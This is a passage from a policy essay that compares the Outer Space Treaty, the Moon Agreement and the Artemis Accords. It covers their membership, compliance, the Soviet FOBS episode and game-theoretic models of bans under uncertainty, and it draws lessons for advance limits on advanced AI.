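# Why some treaties on technologies that barely exist succeed and others fail: the Outer Space Treaty, the Moon Agreement, the Artemis Accords and advanced AI

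## The three space agreements and what success means

An anticipatory agreement is an international agreement that limits a technology before it exists or before states have used it widely. Three well-known examples concern outer space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim any part of space as territory or to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, meaning that they belong to all of humanity and that states should jointly govern their use and share the benefits. The Artemis Accords of 2020, written by the United States and open to any government, set out non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies.

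All three agreements cover the Moon, but support for them has differed widely. Well over a hundred states have joined the Outer Space Treaty, including every major space power. The Moon Agreement has 17 parties, none of them a major space power. The Artemis Accords gathered 78 signatories in six years, but neither China nor Russia has signed. People who want governments to limit advanced AI before it arrives are also asking for an agreement made in advance, so it would help them to know why support for these three differed. The comparison is imperfect because politics and rockets both changed a good deal between 1967 and 2020.

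### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A state usually becomes bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, not when it signs. Signing expresses an intention to join, and until the state decides whether to do so, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is a formal act that often needs a parliament's consent (in the United States, a two-thirds vote of the Senate). A state that never signed can still join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. In either case, the state lodges its document of ratification or accession with a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the official record.

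Decades can pass between signature and ratification. Malaysia signed the Outer Space Treaty in February 1967 and ratified it in October 2025, according to Verdragenbank's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. Some states sign a treaty and never ratify it. India ratified the Outer Space Treaty on 18 January 1982 and signed the Moon Agreement the same day, but it still has not ratified the Moon Agreement.

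A treaty also needs a minimum number of ratifications to enter into force, and its drafters can require particular states to be among them. The Outer Space Treaty required five ratifications, including those of its three depositaries, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. Six other states had ratified by mid-July 1967, but the treaty took effect only on 10 October, when all three depositaries ratified. The Moon Agreement required ratification by any five states. The registration record in the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* lists them as the Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, the Netherlands and Austria. The agreement entered into force in July 1984, although none of the five could reach the Moon.

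Parties can also leave. Saudi Arabia acceded to the Moon Agreement in 2012, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and stopped being a party a year later, according to the status list in the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*.

Soft law, meaning written commitments that states make without binding themselves legally, skips most of this. A minister, an ambassador or the head of a space agency can sign the Artemis Accords, and no ratification follows. A signatory that ignores them breaks a political promise but not a treaty obligation. The United States has come to prefer this form. In April 2026 its delegation told a UN meeting on space law that the existing legal framework was effective and that "We do not need further legally binding agreements", as transcribed in the United Nations' *Outer Space*.

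That meeting was a session of the Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes the committee, founded in 1958, as the principal multilateral platform for cooperation in space; 84 nations attended its June 2026 session. The committee works by consensus, so a text moves forward only when no member objects. It negotiated five treaties, which the UN General Assembly then adopted and opened to all states. The later treaties generally have fewer parties. At the start of 2025, the Outer Space Treaty had 116, the 1968 agreement on rescuing astronauts and the 1972 convention on liability for damage had 100 each, the 1975 convention on registering space objects had 76, and the Moon Agreement had 17, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' yearly count, *Status of International Agreements relating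 to activities in outer space* (UNOOSA, 2025). COPUOS has produced no binding treaty since the Moon Agreement. NASA and the US State Department drafted the Artemis Accords outside the committee.

### From Sputnik to the present

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear warhead about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. By the time the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, either superpower could probably have stationed a bomb in orbit within a few years.

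When the treaty was signed, no state could have occupied or mined any part of the Moon. Soviet and American robots had made the first soft landings there in 1966, but no person had gone beyond low Earth orbit, and on the evening of the signing a fire in a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The treaty therefore banned both something nearly possible and something still remote.

By 5 December 1979, when the General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement, twelve Americans had walked on the Moon and Apollo crews had brought home 382 kilograms of rock and soil. Soviet robots had returned about 300 grams more. People had shown they could reach the Moon, but at enormous expense, and nobody had a way to extract anything there at a profit. Soft landings had also stopped after the Soviet probe Luna 24 in August 1976, and the next was by China's Chang'e 3 in December 2013.

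Eight countries signed the Artemis Accords on 13 October 2020. China was then the only country to have landed softly on the Moon in more than forty years, but several others were preparing landers, and NASA planned to send a crew in 2024. India landed in August 2023, Japan in January 2024 and an American company the following month. NASA now aims to land people in 2028. Nobody mines the Moon yet, but governments and companies plan to, which was hardly true in 1979.

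### Who is inside and who is outside

The Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties as of 1 January 2025, according to the UN. Latvia acceded in May of that year and Malaysia ratified in October. The latest count for the Artemis Accords is 78 signatories, as of 28 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

| | Outer Space Treaty | Moon Agreement | Artemis Accords |
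|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 27 January 1967 | 18 December 1979 | 13 October 2020 |
| In force | 10 October 1967 | 11 July 1984 | Not applicable |
| Legal form | Binding treaty | Binding treaty | Soft law |
| Central rule | No state may claim sovereignty over space or a celestial body; no weapons of mass destruction in orbit | The Moon's resources are the common heritage of mankind, for an international regime to govern | Ten principles for civil exploration; extracting resources is not in itself a territorial claim |
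| Membership | 116 parties on 1 January 2025; Latvia and Malaysia joined later that year | 17 parties | 78 signatories |
| Space powers inside | United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | None | United States, India, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom |
| Space powers outside | None | All of the above; India and France signed but did not ratify | China, Russia |

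Five states have made a soft landing on the Moon: the Soviet Union (whose treaty obligations passed to Russia), the United States, China, India and Japan. All five are parties to the Outer Space Treaty, none is a party to the Moon Agreement, and three have signed the Accords. Iran, which has launched satellites on its own rockets, signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 but never ratified it, so the treaty's coverage of states with some capability in space is very wide but incomplete.

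Despite the political dispute over the two documents, 12 of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties have also signed the Artemis Accords, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands. The other five, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Pakistan and Venezuela, have not.

### Four meanings of success

The most obvious measure of success is the number of members. By that measure, the Outer Space Treaty does best and the Moon Agreement fails, with the Accords in between but growing fast. According to the dates in Verdragenbank, about seventy states, roughly half of the UN's membership at the time, had ratified or acceded to the Outer Space Treaty within six years of its opening. The Accords, also after six years, have 78 signatories, or two-fifths of today's larger UN. The binding treaty therefore spread at least as quickly as the non-binding Accords, even though states had to ratify or accede to it to become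 members.

Counting the states that join an agreement gives San Marino the same weight as China. Governments may sign the Accords "whether or not they have space programs" (SpacePolicyOnline, *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords*, 2026), and many signatories have no prospect of reaching the Moon by themselves. Their support may still matter, because a wide membership can make one reading of the law look normal. But their support doesn't limit anyone's lunar programme, so a better test for most purposes is whether an agreement includes the states that can build and use the technology at scale, or are likely to be able to soon.

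The major space powers change over time. China launched its first satellite in 1970 but acceded to the Outer Space Treaty only on 30 December 1983, so for its first sixteen years the treaty lacked a country that has since brought back samples from the far side of the Moon. An observer in 1975 would have correctly counted all the major space powers as members, since both superpowers had joined, but would have missed that China would become one. The Artemis Accords, by contrast, lack a country whose capability is already plain, as China remains outside them and is working with Russia on a separate lunar station.

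Compliance, the third meaning, is whether members do what they promised. The ranking does not hold on this measure, because the Moon Agreement has a perfect record. But none of its 17 parties has landed its own spacecraft on the Moon, let alone mined it, so none has had a chance to break the rules on resources. The record is therefore no evidence that parties would follow those rules if they were under pressure to break them.

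There is more evidence that states have complied with the Outer Space Treaty. No state has claimed lunar territory. After Apollo 11's crew planted an American flag on the Moon in 1969, the US Congress passed a law stating, in language close to the treaty's, that this was a symbolic gesture and not a claim of sovereignty. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

The clearest challenge to the Outer Space Treaty's rule against territorial claims has come from a party to the treaty. When Colombia ratified it in March 2024, 57 years after signing, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit is part of Colombia. Satellites in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, keep pace with the Earth's rotation and so stay over one spot, which makes the orbit valuable for communications. At least nine governments objected. Canada argued that the declaration was really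 a reservation, a statement by which a state tries to exclude or change a treaty's effect on itself, and that it was inadmissible because it undermined an essential provision. The United States objected on similar grounds in April 2025. Russia followed in May, holding that the declaration had no legal effect, even though the two governments agreed on little at the time. Because Colombia has no means of keeping other countries' satellites out of the orbit, the episode tested what governments say about the rule more than how they act, but the major powers still chose to defend it.

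Even defining compliance is harder for the Accords, because several of the principles call for reasonable efforts, which leaves room for argument about what counts as a breach. SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) also notes that the Accords cover only governments' civil activities, not companies or national security. A signatory could run a military programme on the Moon without departing from them, though the Outer Space Treaty would still restrict it.

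The most demanding measure of success is how much more restraint states show under an agreement than they would have shown without it. High compliance can mean only that the agreement required little, and nobody can observe what states would have done without it. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, such as a programme that a government dropped, a burden it accepted, or a decision in which officials cited the rule and chose differently because of it. This measure matters most to anyone worried about a dangerous technology. The participation of the major powers is almost a precondition for such restraint, since states without the technology have little to hold back.

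The Moon Agreement has probably produced almost no restraint of this kind among its parties. The Accords are hard to judge, partly because they are six years old and there is still little activity on the Moon. They are also meant partly to permit activity. Their principle on resources protects a signatory's freedom to extract them, so a mine on the Moon might be a sign that the Accords have succeeded.

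The Outer Space Treaty is the hardest of the three to judge. It has many parties, including the major powers, and compliance has been good. As far as anyone knows, orbit has stayed free of nuclear weapons for six decades. But the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out that the treaty does not ban sending nuclear warheads through space on ballistic missiles, and by 1967 both superpowers had many such missiles. If those missiles could serve the same purpose as bombs in orbit, the superpowers may have given up something that neither much wanted.

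## The Outer Space Treaty: bans that cost the signatories little

A state that joins a ban gives up an option of its own and gains whatever restraint the ban produces in its rivals. It has reason to join if it values that restraint more than the option. Roughly, it should accept when

p × b > c

where c is what the forbidden activity would be worth to the state itself, b is the harm it would suffer if a rival took up the activity, and p is how far the agreement lowers the chance of that. When the activity is of little use, c is small and a modest gain is enough. But the rival is weighing the same activity. If the rival also sees little use in it, it might have held back without any agreement, so p may be small as well. The long dispute over the Outer Space Treaty is mostly a dispute about p.

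### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves free

Article I leaves every state free to explore and use space, and says that this should benefit all countries, whatever their level of development. That promise could have been burdensome if it obliged states to share their technology. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), a drafting history by two NASA lawyers, describes how American senators asked whether the United States would have to open its communications satellites to everyone. Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the United Nations, replied that the article set out general goals and that sharing any particular satellite would require a separate agreement. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then recorded its understanding that the United States would still decide for itself how to share the benefits.

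Under Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, no state may appropriate space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The US and Soviet drafts had almost the same wording here, and the negotiators spent only a few minutes on it. Neither government had any lunar territory to give up, and each removed the risk that the other would close part of the Moon to it. (Whether mining counts as appropriation became a dispute later.)

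Article IV contains the treaty's arms control provisions. Its first paragraph bans parties from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in outer space in any other way. The second paragraph applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use exclusively for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, installations and fortifications there, along with weapons tests and military manoeuvres, but lets states use military personnel and equipment for research and other peaceful purposes. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. According to the Arms Control Association, the term is commonly taken to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

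| Activity | Does Article IV allow it in Earth orbit? | Does Article IV allow it on the Moon? |
|---|---|---|
| Stationing nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | No | No |
| Sending a nuclear warhead through space on a ballistic missile | Yes, since the missile does not go into orbit | Not applicable |
| Stationing conventional weapons | Yes | No |
| Testing conventional weapons | Yes | No |
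| Military bases and manoeuvres | Yes | No |
| Reconnaissance and military communications satellites | Yes | Not applicable |
| Using military personnel and equipment | Yes | Only for peaceful purposes |

Delegates from India, Japan, Brazil and several other countries asked why the rule on peaceful purposes did not cover the whole of space. Dembling and Arons explain that both superpowers had already launched military satellites, and that trying to ban them would have drawn the talks into wider disputes over disarmament. The Soviet delegate said the question would have to wait until after the treaty. The treaty therefore placed its strictest rules on the Moon, where neither superpower had any forces, and banned only one class of weapon in orbit, where both had military satellites.

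Article VI makes each state responsible for what its agencies and companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and supervise the companies. The US draft had no such provision, but the American delegation accepted the Soviet text with a small change of wording. The United States already regulated its one large private operator, the Communications Satellite Corporation, so the new duty added little.

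Under Article IX, states are to pay due regard to one another's interests, avoid harmful contamination and consult before any activity that they think could seriously interfere with other states' work. Astronomers had already protested about such interference in 1963, when an American military experiment released hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit. According to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate reminded the 1966 talks of a 1962 Soviet proposal under which a state could go ahead with such an activity only after the countries concerned had discussed it and agreed. That would have given other states a veto, whereas Article IX gives them only a right to request consultation.

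### Why orbital bombs were cheap to give up

A bomb in low orbit circles the Earth about every ninety minutes, but the planet turns beneath it, so it comes within reach of a given target only now and then. To strike at a chosen moment, an attacker would need many bombs, each with its own braking rocket and guidance, and one that failed would be hard to repair. A missile in a silo could reach the other superpower in about half an hour at any time of day.

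US Air Force generals nevertheless pressed for research on orbital bombardment in the late 1950s, but Donald Quarles, a deputy secretary of defence, forbade them to include it in their plans, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, Buono's (2025) history of American space diplomacy. In 1962 American intelligence judged that orbital weapons would be less accurate, slower to respond and more vulnerable than ordinary long-range missiles until the end of the decade, but that the Soviet Union might deploy one anyway for propaganda. That September another deputy secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit, since doing so was "just not a rational military strategy". He also warned that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union went first.

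Although orbital weapons looked like poor value in 1962, some well-placed people thought the option was worth keeping. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, argued that such weapons might soon rival missiles launched from land or submarines. They also feared that a ban without inspections would let the Soviet Union secretly develop such a weapon while the United States did not. Thomas Schelling, the leading theorist of arms control, thought much of the public outcry came from "intellectual laziness". He suggested that bombs in orbit might strengthen deterrence by making a Soviet leader less confident that a surprise attack would succeed.

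Each side also stood to gain from banning orbital bombs, which could approach from directions that American warning radars did not face. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected each new weapon to prompt a countermeasure, which would then be countered in turn, at great expense to both sides and with no obvious end.

The ban on orbital bombs also helped the United States protect its spy satellites, which it depended on to find and count Soviet missiles. The Soviet government had long maintained that spying from above violated its sovereignty. In May 1962, when Kennedy ordered a review of the American position on space negotiations, he told officials to avoid any restriction that would harm the secret satellite programme. A ban on orbital bombs helped because it distinguished "aggressive" satellites from merely "military" ones. By the summer of 1963 the Soviet Union had useful spy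 satellites of its own and had dropped its objections. Buono calls this unspoken consent the biggest prize of all. Both superpowers had protected their spy satellites, the military use of space they valued most, by giving up orbital bombs, which they valued much less.

### From resolutions to a treaty

Canada proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space in the spring of 1962, without consulting the United States. American officials initially opposed it because it provided for no inspections. Kennedy asked whether a simple declaration might be enough, with each side monitoring the other by its own means, and in October he approved one over the Joint Chiefs' objections. On 17 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets replied that the United States would first have to remove its bases from Europe and Asia.

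The crisis made both governments readier to bargain, and they started with nuclear tests. The American explosion of July 1962 had filled near-Earth space with radiation, which threatened satellites and made Kennedy worry about the next astronaut due to fly. Talks in Moscow in July 1963 took ten days, and on 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments were confident they could detect explosions in those places without inspectors. They left out underground tests, which are harder to detect, so all three could go on developing warheads.

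On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation. It called on states not to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty later used nearly the same words. Resolution 1962, adopted that December, added most of the treaty's other principles, including the ban on national appropriation. Both superpowers had thus publicly accepted the core of the treaty more than three years before they signed it.

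These resolutions were not binding, which some Americans thought mattered most for the Soviet side. A contemporary article reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017) argued that the Soviet government had proved far more reluctant to violate treaties than UN resolutions. The approach of a Moon landing also made a treaty more urgent. A Soviet probe made the first soft landing in February 1966, President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May, and the two governments submitted their drafts on 16 June.

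The American text, in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), would have banned weapons of mass destruction only "on or near a celestial body". The Soviet text covered all of space. Several non-aligned and Western delegations preferred the wider scope, and the United States agreed to it. The binding ban on these weapons in Earth orbit therefore came from the Soviet draft, although by then the Soviet Union had been testing an orbital weapon for about six months.

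Goldberg later recalled that the two sides were in 80 per cent agreement when talks opened in Geneva on 12 July. Most of the trouble came from duties that would have cost somebody something:

- **Reporting.** The United States wanted every state to report its activities on celestial bodies to the UN. The Soviet delegation would accept only voluntary reports, and Article XI is accordingly vague.
- **Tracking stations.** The Soviet delegation wanted any country that hosted one state's satellite-tracking station to offer the same access to every other party. Countries that hosted American stations objected, and Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, warned that on those terms the two superpowers might be the only signatories. The treaty asks states only to consider such requests.
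- **Inspection.** The United States wanted access to lunar bases at all times. The Soviet Union secured a weaker rule, under which visits take place on a basis of reciprocity and with advance notice, and dropped its demand on tracking stations in exchange.

Developing countries asked for more than the superpowers had offered. The Soviet draft mentioned the benefit of all peoples only in its non-binding preamble, and Brazil insisted on moving the phrase into Article I. The United Arab Republic (now Egypt) proposed that spacefaring states commit to providing facilities to other countries. India called it "disastrous" that the drafts did not cover conventional weapons. Outside the talks, President William Tubman of Liberia wanted to halt space exploration for up to ten years, arguing that knowledge had repeatedly outpaced understanding. Of these demands, the final treaty met only Brazil's.

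Johnson announced agreement on the treaty on 8 December 1966, and the General Assembly endorsed the text on 19 December, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. At the White House signing on 27 January 1967, Johnson called the treaty a first firm step towards keeping space "free forever from the implements of war" (*Remarks at the Signing of the Treaty on Outer Space*, 1967). But General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that military activity in space would probably increase, since the United States would need more reconnaissance to watch for violations. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defence, conceded in his testimony that the Soviet Union could orbit a few nuclear weapons undetected, but said that so few would pose no significant threat. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April.

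Those hearings are good evidence that c was small. Senators repeatedly asked what the treaty would stop the United States from doing, and witnesses almost always answered that it would stop nothing the armed forces had planned. Vance's testimony also shows why the ban could work without reliable inspection. A state can tolerate some undetected cheating when the forbidden weapon would add little to what its rival already has.

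### The fractional orbital bombardment system

On 25 January 1967, two days before the signing, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 139 into an orbit between 144 and 210 kilometres high. Encyclopedia Astronautica lists it as a test of the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS).

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs in a high arc, to between 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres, and radars can detect it from far away. A FOBS missile instead enters a low orbit. Before it completes one orbit, a braking rocket fires for about a minute and the warhead drops towards its target. Flying low shortens the radar warning. Because an object in orbit has no fixed range, the missile can also travel over the South Pole and reach the United States from the south. The main American warning radars, in Alaska, Greenland and England, faced north. But a FOBS weapon was less accurate and less destructive than an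 ordinary missile.

Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, a secret State Department intelligence memo, counted eleven tests between December 1965 and 8 August 1967. The first three did not go into orbit. Of the eight orbital attempts, the first two failed, the one in January 1967 was probably the first success, two more failed that spring, and the last three seemed to work. The Soviet Union was perfecting the weapon while it negotiated and signed the treaty. The United States could not detect a FOBS attack at the time, according to a note the Wilson Center's archive attaches to the memo, but it expected to have suitable satellites by 1970.

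When Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, disclosed FOBS in November 1967, he said that it did not break the treaty because the missile did not complete a full orbit. This was a generous reading, since Article IV bans placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth" and does not specify how long they must stay there. Buono reports that some officials at NASA and the State Department considered FOBS a clear violation. A stronger defence was that the test missiles carried no nuclear warheads, which the Soviet forces stored separately. Staff at the National Security Council preferred to treat FOBS as an extension of the existing missile problem, and one of them warned that hasty accusations would "degrade the Treaty in the eyes of the world". The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* traces how this decision set the threshold for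 what counts as a breach.

The Soviet Union deployed the system in 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, stopped testing it in 1971 and retired its twenty or so missiles in 1983. There is little sign that the treaty caused this. A 1991 report by the Russian strategic forces, which Buono cites, attributed the programme's slowdown to the lack of effective American missile defences, which left FOBS with little to evade. The Wilson Center's note partly credits American satellites, which could detect the launches and so removed much of the surprise. SALT II, the superpowers' 1979 agreement on nuclear arms, did ban fractional orbital missiles by name, but the United States never ratified it.

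The Soviet Union thus went ahead with the one orbital weapon that either superpower found useful, and the United States chose to interpret the ban as not covering it. Yet the Soviet Union never went on to leave armed warheads in orbit. It may have seen no point in doing so, or it may have cared about complying with the ban as the Americans interpreted it. The evidence now public does not settle which.

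### Restraint, or a ban on what nobody wanted

Scholars and advocates disagree about how much the treaty achieved. The historian Hal Brands credits it with creating an atmosphere that made more ambitious arms treaties possible, and the arms control advocates Helen Caldicott and Craig Eisendrath regard it as durable despite its loopholes. Walter McDougall, a historian of the space race, found it "all show and no substance" as a way of making space a sanctuary from weapons. He mocked diplomats for talking as if it had stopped astronauts with flags and ray guns from fighting a colonial war on the Moon. Newspapers had made similar complaints at the time, and the *Chicago Tribune* pointed out that no wars of liberation were brewing on Jupiter. The political scientist Everett Dolman describes the treaty as a "slick diplomatic maneuver" that gave the United States time and checked Soviet expansion.

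McDougall and Dolman, who are often grouped together, criticize the treaty for different reasons. Dolman objects to the motives behind it. If it checked Soviet expansion, as he holds, then it had a real effect and did for the United States what a ban is supposed to do for a state that joins it. McDougall's criticism is about the treaty's effect, and the FOBS episode supports him. So does the growth of anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, which the treaty did little to slow.

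Buono argues that the treaty's believers and doubters are each partly right. He traces the treaty to a decade of work by lawyers who wanted to keep war and empire out of space, and he shows that developing countries fought for parts of the text. He suggests that a deal made purely for show would not have needed that work or those fights. But he accepts that the treaty's language was loose enough to let the arms race continue. His evidence is stronger on why governments wanted a treaty than on whether it changed what they did. He says only that it is "reasonable to speculate" that rivalry would otherwise have pushed them towards the Air Force's vision of space, and he leaves open how much the treaty influenced Soviet decisions about FOBS.

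George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom generalized the doubters' point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states tend to choose treaties they can keep without much effort, so high compliance may reflect that choice more than any power of the treaty. They were answering scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaties even though few treaties punish violations. The Chayeses concluded that breaches come mainly from unclear rules and weak administration, and that punishment matters less than people suppose. Downs and his colleagues judged agreements by their depth, meaning the extra restraint they produce. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating while others comply, and the heavier the penalty needed to deter it. So the good record of shallow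 treaties without penalties is no reason to expect states to keep deep ones without them.

The Outer Space Treaty fits this description well. It has no penalties, yet its record of compliance is good. That record could mean either that the treaty required little of its signatories or that it required a lot and worked.

One reply, from the Chayeses, is that a state's interests are not fixed before it negotiates, because negotiating forces a government to decide what it wants. The American debate of 1962 is a fair example. The government opposed a separate ban at the start of the year but favoured one by the end, after months of argument in which the president overruled his military chiefs.

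A second reply is that, without a treaty, both sides might have built the weapon. A weapon that is not worth building for its own sake may become worth building once a rival has it, as Gilpatric said in 1962. Either outcome can then last, whether neither side builds it or both do. An agreement that requires each side to give up almost nothing can help settle which outcome occurs, and it needs little enforcement because neither side gains much by moving first. In that case p could be large even though c was small. After McNamara's announcement, some Americans did call for an orbital bombardment programme to match the Soviet one. The government declined, but at least partly because it thought the weapon was a bad one, so the episode also fits McDougall's view.

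Researchers have tried to separate the two effects with statistics, mostly outside arms control. Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that governments that accepted a binding International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments were less likely to restrict them afterwards. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that much of the difference disappears after accounting for why those governments accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins reanalysed the data that year with another method and still found an effect. Nobody can run such a test on the ban on orbital bombs, because only two states could have built them at the time and both signed on the same day.

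The last objection is that a treaty's depth can change after states have signed it, because what they would do without it depends on the technology of the day. States gave up little when they accepted Article IV in 1967. If bombs in orbit become more useful, complying with the same text will mean giving up a good deal. That may be happening now. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes Russian work on nuclear-armed satellites and improved orbital bombardment systems.

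## Uncertainty about who will lead

When the United States and the Soviet Union gave up orbital bombs, each could roughly judge the weapon's value by comparing it with the missiles both had. Governments usually know less about a technology that barely exists. They have to guess who will build it first, and a state that expects to be first may see much more to lose from a limit than one that expects to be second.

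Scholars disagree about whether this uncertainty helps. Some economists and political scientists argue that people agree on fair rules most easily before they know who will benefit from them. Justin Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the leading state tends to learn how short its lead is only after the chance to limit the technology has passed.

### The veil of uncertainty

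In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. This was a thought experiment, since real people do know their place. In 1985 the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan replaced it with a "veil of uncertainty" that people really face. Someone choosing a rule behind this veil knows who she is but cannot tell how the rule will affect her over the years it stays in force.

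They compared a single decision with a standing rule. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price for milk because he is almost sure to lose money. He may still accept a general rule that keeps the government out of all prices, since he would lose on milk but might gain on what he buys. The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for people to predict whether it will favor them, and the more sense it makes to choose terms they could tolerate in any position. Buchanan's standard example, according to the economics website Econlib, is the rules on who pays after an accident. Few people know whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly everyone could agree on the rules beforehand.

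Oran Young, a political scientist who studied environmental agreements, brought the idea of a veil of uncertainty into international relations. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why governments set up joint arrangements for some cross-border problems but not for seemingly similar ones. He proposed a model he called institutional bargaining, in which negotiators look for terms that every participant can accept. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he said the veil could come from anything that makes it hard to predict how an institution will affect a participant's interests over time.

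The Outer Space Treaty's rule against claiming territory fits this account. In March 1967, American intelligence thought a Soviet crew would probably reach the Moon in 1970 or 1971, but might do so in the second half of 1969, when the Apollo programme was also aiming to land. If the first to arrive could have claimed land, neither government could have been sure that it would benefit.

The analogy with a constitution is weaker when it comes to permanence. Brennan and Buchanan wrote about rules that people expect to live under for a long time, but a party can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice. A government can sign while it is unsure of its prospects and withdraw once it finds itself ahead. An exit clause makes governments more willing to sign, but it also gives them less assurance that the others will stay.

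*Magna Carta Club*, a blog post by a lecturer on public choice (the economic study of politics), raises a more basic objection, arguing that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an international example. It recognises five states as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967, and forbids all other parties to acquire nuclear weapons. It was clear who gained from this, yet almost every state eventually joined, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of talks on disarmament. So states can agree on a limit even when they know who is ahead, if those behind get something for accepting their position.

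### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers shows when uncertainty helps and when it does not. Two rival states can either race to build a technology or accept a ban that binds them both. One of them expects to lead with probability p. It gains G if it leads and loses L if its rival does, and racing costs it c either way. (The letters p and c stood for other things in the earlier inequality about orbital bombs.) The result it can expect from racing is

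p × G − (1 − p) × L − c

A ban leaves both states where they are, so its value is 0. The state accepts the ban when racing is worth less than that, which is when

p < (L + c) / (G + L)

The rival does the same sum with its own chance of leading, 1 − p.

| | Modest prize, heavy loss | Large prize, lighter loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from leading (G) | 10 | 30 |
| Loss if the rival leads (L) | 20 | 10 |
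| Cost of racing (c) | 2 | 2 |
| A state accepts if its own chance of leading is below | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Both accept if p lies between | 0.27 and 0.73 | No value of p |
| Combined result of a race for the two states | −14 | +16 |

When the prize is modest and losing would do serious harm, even a favourite with a two-in-three chance of winning prefers the ban, because losing would hurt it twice as much as winning would help. When the prize is large, each state accepts the ban only if it puts its own chance of winning below 0.30. If the two states share an estimate, their chances add up to 1 and cannot both be below 0.30, so at least one will reject the ban.

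The difference comes from the total in the last row of the table. In a race, one state gains G, the other loses L and each spends c, so their combined payoff is G − L − 2c. Both states prefer a ban at some range of odds if this total is negative, but not if it is positive. A veil of uncertainty therefore cannot make both states prefer a ban when the winner's gain exceeds the loser's loss plus what both spend on the race.

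Caution can make states more willing to accept a ban. Brennan and Buchanan expected people facing real uncertainty to avoid possible disasters, which in this example means giving extra weight to L. If both states treated the lighter loss of 10 as if it were 30, the threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.53, and both would accept a ban if the odds were close to even.

This assumes that the states agree about the odds. Suppose the odds really are even and the prize is modest, but each state puts its own chance of winning at 0.75. Each then expects to gain 0.5 from racing (7.5 − 5 − 2), so both refuse a ban that would have benefited them. On average, each will actually lose 7 (5 − 10 − 2). With a smaller error, such as an estimate of 0.6, both would still accept the ban. But a ban needs both states, so one overconfident state can block it, and the state that really is ahead can do so with the smallest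 error. If its true chance is 0.65, it should accept the ban, but it will refuse if it thinks its chance is 0.75.

### How secrecy hides a short lead

In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil gives a reason to expect such mistakes. He starts from the fact that most arms control deals with weapons that at least one side already has. He thinks this is only partly because governments cannot foresee what a new technology will do, and he asks why states would rather wait even when control in advance is possible.

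He sets out his answer in a formal model with "endogenous learning", meaning that what states find out about one another depends on their own choices. The argument has five steps:

1. A state moves ahead in a new technology and keeps its work secret, so that rivals cannot copy it.
2. Secrecy also makes it hard for states to judge their relative progress.
3. With no clear sign of a close rival, the leader sees little reason to accept a limit and carries on.
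4. By the time it learns that a rival is following fast, the technology is already emerging or in use.
5. The leader is then stuck in a competition that it cannot win.

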